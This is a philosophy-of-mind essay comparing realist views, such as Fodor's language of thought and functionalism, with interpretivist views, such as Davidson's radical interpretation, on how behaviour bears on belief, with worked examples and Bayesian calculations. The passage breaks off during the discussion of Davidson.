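# Realist and interpretivist accounts of intentionality, and what behaviour has to do with having a mind

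## Two ways behaviour can bear on the mind

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about the weather and a fear can be about a neighbour's dog, while a puddle is not about anything. (The everyday sense of the word, doing things on purpose, is separate.) Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person, an animal or a machine to have intentional states, and much of the disagreement concerns behaviour. Realists think that behaviour reveals what a creature believes and wants, whereas interpretivists think that behaviour helps to make it true that the creature has those beliefs and desires.

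When a woman looks out of the window, picks up an umbrella and leaves the house, we say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short. Reports of them have the general form "S A that P", in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence. The that-clause gives the attitude's content. People can take different attitudes to the same content, as when a farmer hopes that it will rain and a bride fears that it will.

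Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire. If the day stays dry, the woman's belief was false. If she gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. We need both attitudes to explain why she took the umbrella. Something that acts because of what it believes and wants, as we suppose she does, is an intentional agent.

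In *Perceiving*, Chisholm (1957) revived the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that an attitude can have an object that does not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were no honest men, but he could not sit in a tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm turned this into tests on sentences. "James believes there are tigers in India" does not imply that there are tigers there, or that there are none, and neither does its denial. Referring to the same man in a different way can also turn a truth into a falsehood. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although Eisenhower was that man. Chisholm claimed that we never need sentences like these to describe merely physical things, but do need them, or special vocabulary in their place, to describe minds. If he was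 right, anyone who hopes to say what a belief is by describing bodily movements has a problem.

### Evidence or constitution

A fever is evidence of infection. It makes an infection more probable, but people can have either without the other, and a blood test can outweigh the thermometer reading. By contrast, if a white rook and the black king stand on the same file with nothing between them, the king is in check. The rules of chess make this true, not just probable, and no further test could show otherwise. Philosophers call facts of this sort constitutive.

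For the realist, behaviour is evidence of mental states, much as a fever is evidence of an illness. Suppose a woman reaches for an umbrella. The realist explains this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, and that this belief and desire are internal states with content that together cause her to reach. Reaching for an umbrella is good evidence of those states, but it can mislead, since someone may only be returning the umbrella to a friend. On the realist view, the states would exist even if nobody were ever in a position to ascribe them.

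Interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. On this view, the woman's carrying an umbrella is part of what makes it true that she believes it will rain, though it isn't enough by itself. She has the belief if the interpretation that makes best sense of everything she does and would do includes it, and no further inner fact could prove that interpretation wrong. Because actual onlookers are hasty and ill-informed, interpretivists often explain "correctly" by appeal to an ideal interpreter, an imagined judge who has all the permitted data and makes no mistakes.

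Realists hold that two systems could share every behavioural disposition and still differ in what they believe, because different inner states could in principle underlie the same conduct. Interpretivists deny this. On their view, a system's dispositions settle what it believes, just as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard settle whether the king is in check. The Stanford entry on belief describes an alien called Rudolfo who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist, with dispositions that are normal by human standards. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. If nothing in Rudolfo represents the scoring rules, an interpretivist will still say he believes this, but a realist who ties belief to inner representations has to say he does not, despite our excellent evidence that he does.

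A realist may think that such a pair of systems would be extremely rare, or even physically impossible, but she denies that the sameness of behaviour is what makes the beliefs the same. An interpretivist may grant that only something with a brain much like ours could behave like Rudolfo, but he will add that the brain matters to belief only because it produces the behaviour. Some interpretivists also let the interpreter consult a subject's surroundings or history, and for them the two systems must match in those respects too.

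Interpretivists count behavioural dispositions as well as actual behaviour, meaning what a system would outwardly do in circumstances that may never arise. They need to because most of what people believe never shows in what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and an American homebody who believes there is at least one church in Nice. If only actual behaviour counted, interpretivism could not account for these beliefs. If the woman had stayed indoors all day, she would still have been disposed to bring in the washing and to say "yes" when someone asked her about rain.

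Movement also differs from action. "Her fingers close on the handle and her arm rises" describes a movement, while "She takes the umbrella to keep dry" describes an action and already ascribes a desire. Ryle (1949) made a similar point about birds in *The Concept of Mind*. A migrating bird may be doing nothing at that moment except flying south, but "it is migrating" can be wrong in more ways than "it is flying south". If we allow descriptions of action into the behaviour that is supposed to settle what someone believes, the claim that behaviour settles it becomes nearly empty, because those descriptions already ascribe attitudes. The interesting claim is that movements and sounds, described without ascribing attitudes, settle what someone believes.

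### Analytical behaviourism and its failure

Analytical behaviourism, also known as logical behaviourism, was the most ambitious attempt to reduce the mind to behaviour. In its strongest form, it held that we can translate all talk about mental states into talk about actual and possible behaviour. This is a thesis about what mental words mean, whereas psychologists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner aimed to establish what psychology should study and to explain behaviour by stimuli and learning history.

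The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* traces part of the doctrine's appeal to a mistaken inference. We ascribe beliefs to other people on the basis of their behaviour, and we learn the word "believe" in connection with behaviour. From this, people infer that believing consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The premises support treating behaviour as evidence of belief (the fever case above), but not as what belief consists in (the chessboard case). When doctors had only symptoms to go on in diagnosing polio, the disease still did not consist in its symptoms.

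The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna around 1930, had a more principled reason for taking the step. They held that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would verify it. According to Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965), they were also copying logicians, who had managed to treat numbers as constructions out of sets. The positivists hoped to treat mental events as constructions out of behaviour in the same way. Nobody ever completed the project, but Stich quotes two sample analyses in *The Theory-Theory*, a chapter of his 1983 book on everyday psychology. Carl Hempel took "Paul has a toothache" to abbreviate a list of test sentences, such as that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, and that he says "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is the matter. (Hempel's full list also included a decayed tooth and processes in the nervous system, so it was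 not purely behavioural.) Rudolf Carnap proposed, as a first pass, that John believes that snow is white if and only if John is disposed to respond affirmatively to "Snow is white" or to some logically equivalent sentence.

Ryle's version was looser and, to my ear at least as a piece of description, much better.

Ryle thought it a mistake to look for a single activity that believing consists of. A grocer sells sugar, weighs tea and wraps butter, but he has no separate activity of "grocing". Similarly, a man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin skates warily, warns other skaters, agrees when somebody calls it thin, draws conclusions from its being thin, shudders and pictures disasters. Ryle called statements about dispositions like these "inference-tickets". Saying that the man believes the ice is thin entitles us to predict and explain what he does, and does not report a hidden event.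 But picturing disasters is not outward behaviour, which is partly why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Ryle as "arguably" a liberal dispositionalist, someone who counts private thoughts and feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief.

The strict definitions fail on easy cases. Stich points out that Paul may be rehearsing a part in a play, or may be in agony and too proud to show it, while John may expect an honest answer about snow to get him attacked. Chisholm showed in detail why patching the definitions doesn't help, and Peter Geach independently made much the same point. What a belief leads to depends on what else the person believes and wants. The belief that it will rain disposes the woman to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and doesn't want to get wet. Someone who loves walking in the rain can have the same belief and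 leave the umbrella at home. If we add the missing desire to the definition, we are using one mental term to define another.

Chisholm tested this on expectation, which he thought the most promising case for the other side. Under the proposed definition, S expects E if and only if S is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if E were to occur, or disrupted if and only if E were not to occur. Here "fulfilled" and "disrupted" stand for something physiological, such as reinforcement and shock. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. He may meet her but take her for someone else, in which case no fulfilment follows, so the definition must also require him to perceive that she is his aunt. He may meet her at the station while believing he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her, so the definition must include something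 about where he believes he is. He may also care too little about his aunt to react, so it must require him to be looking for her, and even then a stronger desire may distract him. Each addition relies on a term such as "perceive", "believe" or "look for", which is the kind of term the definition was meant to remove.

Chisholm allowed that we might one day define the simple expectancies of infants and animals in physical terms, and claimed only that Brentano's thesis stands until someone completes such a programme. Stich goes further, saying of behaviouristic definitions that "when they are not patently inadequate, they are inevitably circular". Defining all the mental terms at once avoids the circle. Stich borrows an illustration from David Lewis, in which a detective explains a murder by telling a long story about X, Y and Z. The listeners learn what the three names mean from the story,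 because each name stands for whoever played that part in it. Mental terms might get their meaning together in the same way, from a theory of how beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions affect one another. This idea leads to functionalism, on which a state is a belief because of its causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other states, so that each belief no longer has to be translated into behaviour.

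After philosophers gave up the translations, some still held that certain links between mental states and behaviour hold because of what the words mean, so that someone in pain must, for example, normally wince. Putnam attacked this weaker thesis by comparing pain to a disease. Once researchers had found the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms did not have polio after all. The word "polio" had referred to whatever normally causes the symptoms. On this model, pain is the normal cause of wincing and groaning, and, as Putnam put it, "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects".

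Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" to show how far pain can be separated from pain behaviour. For ideological reasons, they have trained themselves to suppress all involuntary signs of pain. They feel pain and dislike it, but mention it only in pleasant, even voices. Someone might object that their children would still howl, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born sharing the adults' convictions. He then imagined the "super-super-spartans" of X-world, who don't even talk about pain and pretend not to know what it is, though each may be thinking that he will scream if it goes on for another minute. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, then "X is in pain" does not by itself entail any statement about behaviour, not even one qualified by "normally".

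A behaviourist can object that the X-world story is untestable, but Putnam replied that this is true only if we confine ourselves to overt behaviour. Suppose scientists discovered brain waves that a simple scheme could decode into people's unspoken thoughts, and the X-worlders' waves decoded into complaints about pain. The best explanation would be that they were in pain, though Putnam accepted that later evidence might overturn it. The behaviourist could also borrow a reply that the Royal Institute of Philosophy offers against stories about zombies (creatures physically like us but without experience), which is that a total pretence is no longer a pretence but a way of life. This reply looks weak against the X-world story, since X-worlders differ inwardly from people who feel nothing. Saying that an X-worlder would wince if he gave up his ideology doesn't help much either. He probably would,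 but "gave up his ideology" is a mental description, so the definition falls back into Chisholm's circle.

Pain is a sensation, not an attitude, so an interpretivist about belief could accept Putnam's claim that the X-worlders are in pain. But the X-worlders also have hidden attitudes, since each of them wants to scream and believes that he is in pain. An interpretivist has to either find some difference in their dispositions, perhaps in what a convert would do, or deny that the story is coherent as told.

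In *Behaviourism, analytic*, Braddon-Mitchell (1998) finds a different objection the most telling. We ordinarily think Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. But if his jealousy is just his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself.

### What interpretivism keeps

Interpretivists share the behaviourist's interest in what an observer could see, but they don't try to translate statements about belief into statements about behaviour. On their view, "she believes it will rain" doesn't mean that she moves in a particular pattern, and they can accept everything Chisholm wrote about Jones and his aunt. Critics sometimes treat the two doctrines as the same despite this difference.

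The interpretivist ascribes a whole system of attitudes. Carrying an umbrella fits believing that it will rain and wanting to stay dry, but it fits equally well with believing that the sun will be fierce and wanting shade, or with believing that a friend wants the umbrella back. So the interpreter considers everything else the woman does, says or would do, and looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of all of it. She has the belief about rain because it belongs to that set. Chess again gives a rough parallel. Whether White can force a win depends only on the rules and the position, including whose turn it is, but no fact about a single rook amounts to White being able to force a win.

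Chisholm's argument is very strong against defining beliefs one at a time in terms of behaviour, but it leaves open whether all of a creature's behavioural dispositions together fix all of its attitudes. Putnam's X-world is an objection to the claim that they do, and interpretivists need to answer it.

Most interpretivists say that beliefs are real, so the word "realism" can mislead here. Eliminativists, such as Paul Churchland, deny that beliefs are real and expect a mature science of the brain to drop them as chemistry dropped phlogiston. Daniel Dennett, who with Donald Davidson is one of the two best-known interpretivists, defends a qualified realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains views like his by comparison with the equator. We say something true about the Congo's position when we say that it lies on the equator, even though no red stripe runs through it. Interpretivists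 can likewise hold that the woman really does believe it will rain. They reject the stronger realist claim that her belief is an inner state which causes her to take the umbrella, and which would be there whether or not anyone could ascribe it.

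## Realism: attitudes as inner states that cause behaviour

When realists say that the woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain, they mean that her belief caused her action, just as a sheared bolt can cause a bridge to fall. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its most developed defence in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). Bermúdez (2006) reprints the opening chapter of *Psychosemantics* in *Philosophy of Psychology*. In a passage that Klempner (1997) quotes in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, Fodor writes that if his wanting isn't literally responsible for his reaching, then practically everything he believes is false "and it's the end of the world".

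Fodor counts a psychology as recognising attitudes only if it recognises states with three properties. We must be able to evaluate them against the world, beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or frustrated. They must have causes and effects, and most of what common sense supposes about those causes and effects must be right. He insists that the same state has both the content and the causal power. Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father is true because of how his father died, and that same belief makes him behave badly towards his mother.

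### The case for inner sentences

Fodor starts from how well everyday psychology predicts what people do. Suppose a stranger invites him to give a lecture, and he answers, "I'll be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight." The stranger infers an intention from these sounds, and then infers from the intention that his body will come through a particular gate some days later. She is usually right, though she has never met him and controls none of the conditions. In practice, physics can't make this prediction, and Fodor advises anyone who wants to know where he will be next Thursday to ask him.

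Some philosophers object that the generalisations behind such predictions are all qualified. For example, people do what they say they will do, other things being equal. If that phrase covers lying, talking in one's sleep and anything else that might go wrong, the generalisation may mean only that people do what they say unless they don't. Fodor replies with a comparison to geology. A meandering river erodes its outside bank, other things being equal. It won't if it dries up or somebody builds a concrete wall along the bank, and geologists can't list these exceptions in their own vocabulary, because walls are not a geological matter. Nobody concludes that the claim about rivers is empty. Everyday psychology has exceptions too, and we turn to neurology to explain some of them, such as a man's failure to recognise familiar objects after a stroke.

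That seems a good answer, but it shows only that everyday psychology gets something right. Dennett is just as impressed by its predictions, but he does not infer that each belief corresponds to a separate inner cause. Fodor has better evidence in how thoughts lead to one another. At the end of "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes explains how he came to suspect the doctor's snake. He had noticed a ventilator, a dummy bell-rope hanging down to the bed and a bed clamped to the floor, and he knew that the doctor kept creatures from India. Holmes is telling Watson both what caused his suspicion and why Watson should share it. The same list does both because thoughts so often cause other thoughts that they support. Associationists, who explained thinking by the tendency of ideas to call up other ideas, never managed to explain why thoughts do this.

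Computers suggest an explanation. A machine could have a single rule: wherever it finds a string of the form "P and Q", it copies whatever is to the left of "and" onto a new line. The machine responds only to shapes, but if the original string is true, so is the copy, whatever the letters mean. Rules of this kind can reproduce much valid reasoning, within limits that logicians know well. Fodor compares a symbol's form to the shape of a key, which determines which locks it opens. If thinking involves symbols, and their physical form determines what they cause, then a brain could work through a good argument without any part of the brain understanding it.

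He calls the resulting view the representational theory of mind. In its basic form, it says that for any attitude A towards a proposition P, there is a computational relation R and a mental representation M such that

- M means that P, and
- a creature has A towards P if and only if it stands in R to M.

A mental process, such as working out that one should take an umbrella, is a causal sequence of these representations. Fodor adds that the representations belong to an inner language, the language of thought. He often says that to believe something is to have a symbol with that meaning in one's "belief box". The farmer who hopes for rain and the bride who fears it have symbols with the same meaning in different boxes. The boxes stand for different roles a symbol can play in the brain, not for different places in it. A symbol in the belief box affects inferences and plans differently from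 one in the hope box.

One reason to posit inner sentences, rather than a separate unstructured marker for each belief, is productivity. People can think indefinitely many different things, including things nobody has thought before, such as that elephants despise bowling. A finite stock of parts and some rules for combining them would explain this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the content of a complex representation must then depend on the contents of its simple constituents. But a sceptic can reply that human beings are finite, so any of us would eventually run out of new thoughts. Klempner explains that Fodor therefore preferred to rely on systematicity, which doesn't require infinite capacities. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the postman can also think that the postman chased the dog. We should expect this if the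 two thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements. By contrast, a traveller who had learned a language from a phrase book might be able to ask for the station but not for the post office.

The argument supports the claim that mental representations have structure much better than the claim that they are sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that maps are systematic too, since a map showing the river north of the mountain can be redrawn with the mountain north of the river. Maps also explain why one change of mind brings so many others with it. Moving the mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else, whereas someone who alters one sentence has to infer the consequences. But sentences make better sense of inconsistent believers, because it is easy to write two sentences that contradict each other and hard to draw a map that contradicts itself.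 The question is still open, and defenders of Fodor's hypothesis now put it more cautiously than the word "language" suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025), the distinctive claim is that mental representations share core features with formal languages.

Realism doesn't depend on whether there is a language of thought. Klempner rejects the language of thought and takes attitudes to be complex behavioural dispositions, but still holds that they cause behaviour. Findings about how human brains work also don't settle what belief is. Even if human thought runs on inner sentences, it doesn't follow that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has no beliefs if he works differently. To conclude that he has none, the realist must add that "belief" refers to whatever inner kind of state normally produces the behaviour, just as Putnam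 held that "polio" refers to whatever normally produces its symptoms. An interpretivist can accept everything the psychologists find and still reject that claim about "belief".

### Functional roles and the Ramsey sentence

The image of a belief box leaves open what a state has to do to be in it. Functionalists try to specify this by describing a belief's causal role. In a survey of work on belief, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) divide this role into input conditions (evidence of rain typically causes the belief that it is raining), output conditions (the belief typically leads people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true) and conditions on how the belief interacts with other mental states. Chisholm showed that it is difficult to state these conditions without using the mental terms they are meant to define.

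Lewis's detective story, from the previous section, shows how to do it. Start with a very small theory of the belief that it is raining:

1. Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes typically causes the belief that it is raining.
2. This belief and the desire to stay dry typically cause the person, on going out, to take an umbrella.
3. This belief and the desire to answer honestly typically cause the person to say "yes" when someone asks whether it is raining.

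Now replace the belief with the variable $b$, the desire to stay dry with $d$ and the desire to answer honestly with $h$, and write the whole theory as $T(b,d,h)$. The claim that there are states related in this way is called a Ramsey sentence, after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey:

$$\exists b\,\exists d\,\exists h\;T(b,d,h)$$

A definition of the belief follows. A person $x$ believes that it is raining if and only if

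$$\exists b\,\exists d\,\exists h\,[\,T(b,d,h)\ \wedge\ x\text{ is in state }b\,]$$

*The Theory-Theory* compares this to the detective opening by saying that there exist three people, whom he will call X, Y and Z. The right-hand side no longer contains any mental terms, which removes Chisholm's circle. A serious version would need many more clauses, since all sorts of states might satisfy these three. It would also depend heavily on the word "typically". In Stich's example, a placid dog called Fido typically howls at X, though not every time, and occasionally howls at other people. If Fido stays quiet on one of X's visits, it is still true that he typically howls at X. Similarly, someone who believes that it is raining but leaves the umbrella at home is not a counterexample.

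Functionalism makes behaviour part of the definition of belief. A state that didn't tend to make people take umbrellas or say "yes" when asked would not be the belief that it is raining. On this view, the link between belief and behaviour is therefore not wholly like the link between infection and fever. But the woman's reaching for her umbrella this morning is still only evidence of her belief, because she could reach for it without the belief or have the belief without reaching.

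Behaviour alone does not satisfy the definition either. The Ramsey sentence is true of a body only if there is a state in it that rain causes and that in turn causes the reaching and the talking. If the body's movements merely happened to fit the pattern, with no such state inside it, the sentence would be false. (Lookup-table machines, which find each response in a vast stored list, are a harder case.) The definition leaves open what the state consists of. Stich imagines that the detective's story includes a W who slammed the French windows, and that the detective doesn't know whether W was a person or a spirit. Similarly, neurons might fill the role in the woman and something quite different in Rudolfo.

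Functionalists disagree about where the clauses should come from. Some take them from common sense. Others, including Fodor, expect psychologists to discover them, so belief can be studied by experiment and common sense could be wrong about many of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Dennett as a functionalist, since an interpretationist can treat $b$, $d$ and $h$ as posits of an interpreter's theory. Accepting the formula is therefore not enough to make someone a realist. A realist also takes "there is a state that causes" literally, as a claim about a real inner state and its effects.

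The behavioural clauses raise a further difficulty for both realists and interpretivists. "Takes an umbrella" describes an action, but a strict definition should mention only movements. Fodor doubts that any useful generalisations connect mental states with mere movements. A burnt child avoids the fire, for example, but which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. If Fodor is right, a functionalist who insists on pure movements may have no true clauses to use. An interpretivist who wants movements and sounds to settle what people believe will first have to identify the actions in them.

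### Behaviour as evidence

Bayes's rule shows how much a single piece of behaviour should count for a realist. Suppose that before the woman leaves the house we give a probability of 0.3 to her believing that it will rain. If she believes it, the chance that she takes an umbrella is 0.8, and if she doesn't, it is 0.1. She takes one. Writing $B$ for the belief and $U$ for the umbrella,

$$P(B\mid U)=\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.1}=\frac{0.24}{0.31}\approx 0.77$$

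In setting the figure at 0.8, we assume that she probably wants to stay dry and knows what umbrellas are for. Such an assumption would make a definition of belief circular, but it is acceptable in an argument from evidence, because we may use what we already think about her mind to find out more.

The 0.1 already covers every other reason for carrying an umbrella, including returning it to a friend. We can treat that reason separately by supposing there was a 0.05 chance that she was returning the umbrella and did not expect rain, in which case she was certain to take it.

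| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that she takes it | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects rain | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| She is returning it and does not expect rain | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Taking the umbrella is slightly better evidence for the errand than for the belief, since its chance is 1 if she is on the errand and 0.8 if she expects rain. The belief remains more probable only because it was more probable to begin with. To separate the two, we need behaviour that is much more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose she brings in the washing before she goes, and the chance of this is 0.6 if she expects rain and 0.1 otherwise. The probability that she expects rain rises to about 0.95. Suppose instead that the washing was already in, so that leaving it alone is no evidence either way,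 and that she turns into her friend's street. If the chance of that turn is 0.9 on the errand hypothesis and 0.1 on the other hypotheses, the probability of the belief falls to about 0.34 and that of the errand rises to about 0.63.

For a realist, evidence of a belief could also come from inside the brain. Klempner says that if Fodor is right, someone with a good enough brain scanner and enough psychology could point and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white." Nobody can do this, but imagine a scan that detects the rain belief nine times in ten when it is there and gives a false alarm one time in twenty when it isn't. If the woman has turned into her friend's street and the scan is positive, the probability that she expects rain rises back to about 0.90, and she probably just happens to be walking that way.

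An interpretivist can accept all of these calculations, since he thinks the woman's dispositions determine what she believes, and one morning's behaviour is only a small sample of them. He disagrees with the realist about hypotheses that agree on everything she does and would do. These hypotheses assign the same probability to any given behaviour, so only evidence about her inner states could favour one of them. The interpretivist denies that they are rival hypotheses about her beliefs.

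### What makes an inner state about rain

The realist account so far assumes that an inner symbol can mean that it will rain, without explaining how. The meaning of a pattern of firing neurons isn't obvious from the pattern itself, and if it depended on how somebody interpreted the pattern, realism would become a form of interpretivism. According to *Has content been naturalized?* (1991), Fodor set two conditions on an acceptable account of content. It must be physicalistic, which rules out explaining meaning in terms of other meanings or beliefs. It must also be atomistic, so that what one symbol means doesn't depend on what all the others mean. Interpretivists reject atomism from the start, because they assign a whole system of attitudes at once.

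Informational theories begin with natural signs. Smoke means fire, in one sense of "means", because there is generally no smoke without fire. Similarly, an inner state may be about rain because it occurs when there is rain. But it is hard to see how such a state could be mistaken. Suppose a lawn sprinkler behind a hedge makes a woman think that it is raining. If her inner state means whatever regularly causes it, it means "rain or sprinkler", and her thought is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

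Fred Dretske, the American philosopher who did most for this approach, answered by appealing to functions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an organism represents that P when it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if P, and the subsystem is in that state. A thing can fail to perform its function, so error is possible. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets which, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. If someone moved these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, their magnets would steer them up into the oxygen. Whether they would then be misrepresenting anything depends on whether the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water or only magnetic north, and it isn't obvious what could decide that. Dretske doesn't credit bacteria with beliefs in any case, since he thinks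 beliefs require an integrated set of such subsystems, partly the product of associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regards how rich the set must be as largely a question of terminology.

Fodor wanted an account without functions, and he called his proposal asymmetric dependence. Sprinklers set off the woman's symbol only because rain does. If rain had never set it off, a sprinkler behind a hedge wouldn't either. Rain's effect doesn't depend on the sprinkler's in the same way, because she could learn to tell sprinklers from showers and rain would still set off the symbol. So the symbol means rain, and she is mistaken when a sprinkler sets it off.

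Critics have asked why the same reasoning doesn't make the symbol mean a pattering sound on the window. Rain affects the woman through such sounds, so if they stopped setting off the symbol, rain might stop setting it off too. Fodor replies that rain can reach her by many routes, including streaks on the glass, a wet coat in the hall and someone telling her, and that her response to rain doesn't depend on any one of them. This is plausible for people but less so for creatures with only one way of detecting a thing. If the account works, it lets realists separate content from behaviour, because content then depends on lawful connections between the world and the symbol and not on what the woman does about the rain.

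The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives behaviour a much larger role. Her approach, teleosemantics, explains a sign's content by what uses it and the conditions under which that use has succeeded. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive when there really was danger nearby, and those occasions explain why beavers still slap and dive. So the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, which a theory based on correlation has trouble explaining. Inner states work the same way, except that their users are other parts of the same animal. A state in the woman is about rain if the systems that act on states of its kind have done their job in the past because it was raining at the time. Some thoughts are too new to have a history of their own, and Millikan explains their content by the history of their parts and of the rules for combining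 them.

On this view, behaviour is again more than evidence. Past successes, many of them behavioural, help determine that the state is about rain. Some of these successes belong to the woman's ancestors, and none are the present successes or dispositions that an interpreter would look at. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, states in two individuals could have the same causal roles now and still differ in function because their histories differ. The usual test case is Swampman, who duplicates a man but has no history. Millikan is a realist about the state and its causal power, but she holds that much of what fixes its content lies in the past, outside the person who has it.

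### Beliefs that nobody has stored

In a 1977 review of *The Language of Thought*, Dennett pointed out that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though few had ever considered the matter. They also believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and no brain has room to store a separate sentence for each. If believing something requires a representation with that content, people seem to lack most of the beliefs we ascribe to them.

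Realists usually reply that a person stores a small number of beliefs and the rest follow from them. The woman may have stored that wild animals don't wear clothes, that zebras are wild animals and that an overcoat is a piece of clothing, and the belief about zebras follows. Fodor makes the general point with theorems of arithmetic he has never thought of. He suggests that we identify a person's merely dispositional beliefs with whatever follows, by rules of inference she explicitly accepts, from the beliefs she has actually had in mind. Taken literally, this gives her far too many beliefs. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and the usual rules would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those whose proofs are too long for anyone to finish reading. Other realists therefore count only what she could derive quickly or easily. Since quickness is a matter of degree,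 there will be no sharp line between what she believes and what she doesn't.

Fodor is content to leave this vague because he thinks only thoughts that actually occur can cause anything, and merely dispositional beliefs can't. He is prepared to be "a little operationalist" about merely dispositional ones. This comes close to granting that what makes it true that the woman believes the fact about zebras is what she would conclude or say if the question came up. He and an interpretivist therefore disagree little about this very large class of beliefs.

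Dennett's review also describes a case that is harder for Fodor than the zebras. The designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. The tendency emerged from many other features of how the program worked. The program plays this way in every game, so its belief isn't just a potential one that it would arrive at if someone asked.

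In reply, Fodor distinguishes the rules that govern how a system operates from the thoughts that occur in it. Some rules have to be built into the machinery, because a computer whose rules were all just written down inside it would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard. So the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early needs no symbol of its own, but the board positions do, because the program computes over them. When a thought is an episode in a mental process, its content must be explicitly represented, and if it isn't, Fodor's theory is false. He sums this up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation."

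This means the theory could be false, but it also creates a problem for ordinary explanations. The woman walks across the hall to fetch her umbrella, and she would not do so unless she believed that the floor would hold her. It seems unlikely that a sentence about the floor's strength occurs in her thinking every time she crosses a room. If none does, then by Fodor's rule the belief about the floor is not among the causes of her walking, even though we can cite it to explain why she walked. Fodor could reply that she walks from habit, and that only a contrary belief, such as that the boards are rotten, would have to be represented in order to stop her. That seems right about floors, but it means that we sometimes explain what a person did by a belief that did not cause it, and interpretivists can ask how many of our other explanations are like that.

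## Davidson and Lewis: attitudes fixed by the best overall interpretation

If having a belief is being correctly interpretable as having it, interpretivists need to say what makes an interpretation correct. Donald Davidson approached this through language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asks what we would have to know to understand a man called Kurt when he says "Es regnet", and what evidence could give us that knowledge. We cannot rely on a dictionary, a bilingual friend or anything we already know about Kurt's thoughts. Interpreting someone from scratch like this is radical interpretation. Davidson thought we interpret our neighbours in much the same way, but that our assumptions are harder to overlook with a foreign speaker.

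### From "Es regnet" to a theory of Kurt

Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" while a lawn sprinkler patters against his window. He is mistaken if the words mean that it is raining, but right if they mean that water is falling outside. We could decide between these interpretations if we knew either what he believed or what his words meant, but we know neither. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time.

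He starts from the attitude of holding a sentence true. We can often tell that a stranger is sincerely asserting something without having any idea what it is. So the interpreter notes that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and that it is raining near him at noon on Saturday. If Kurt and people who talk like him generally hold the sentence true when it is raining near them and not otherwise, she has evidence for a hypothesis:

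"Es regnet" is true, when a German speaker $x$ says it at time $t$, if and only if it is raining near $x$ at $t$.

She needs a statement of this kind for every sentence of Kurt's language, including sentences that nobody has yet spoken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* traces this demand to speakers' ability to understand indefinitely many sentences despite their finite capacities. The theory must therefore derive the truth conditions of whole sentences from a finite number of axioms about their parts, as the logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to do for formal languages. One axiom might be that a sentence made by joining two others with "und" is true if and only if both of them are. Together with axioms for "Es regnet" and "Es schneit", it implies that "Es regnet und es schneit" is true when it is raining and snowing. The interpreter can then check whether Kurt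 holds that sentence true when it is sleeting.

Davidson suggests that the interpreter first look for words that behave like "and", "not" and "every", which she can find from patterns in the sentences that speakers accept together. She then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which speakers accept or reject depending on their surroundings. Finally, she takes up the sentences that speakers disagree about, or whose acceptance doesn't vary with anything she can see. She may have to revise earlier results in light of later ones.

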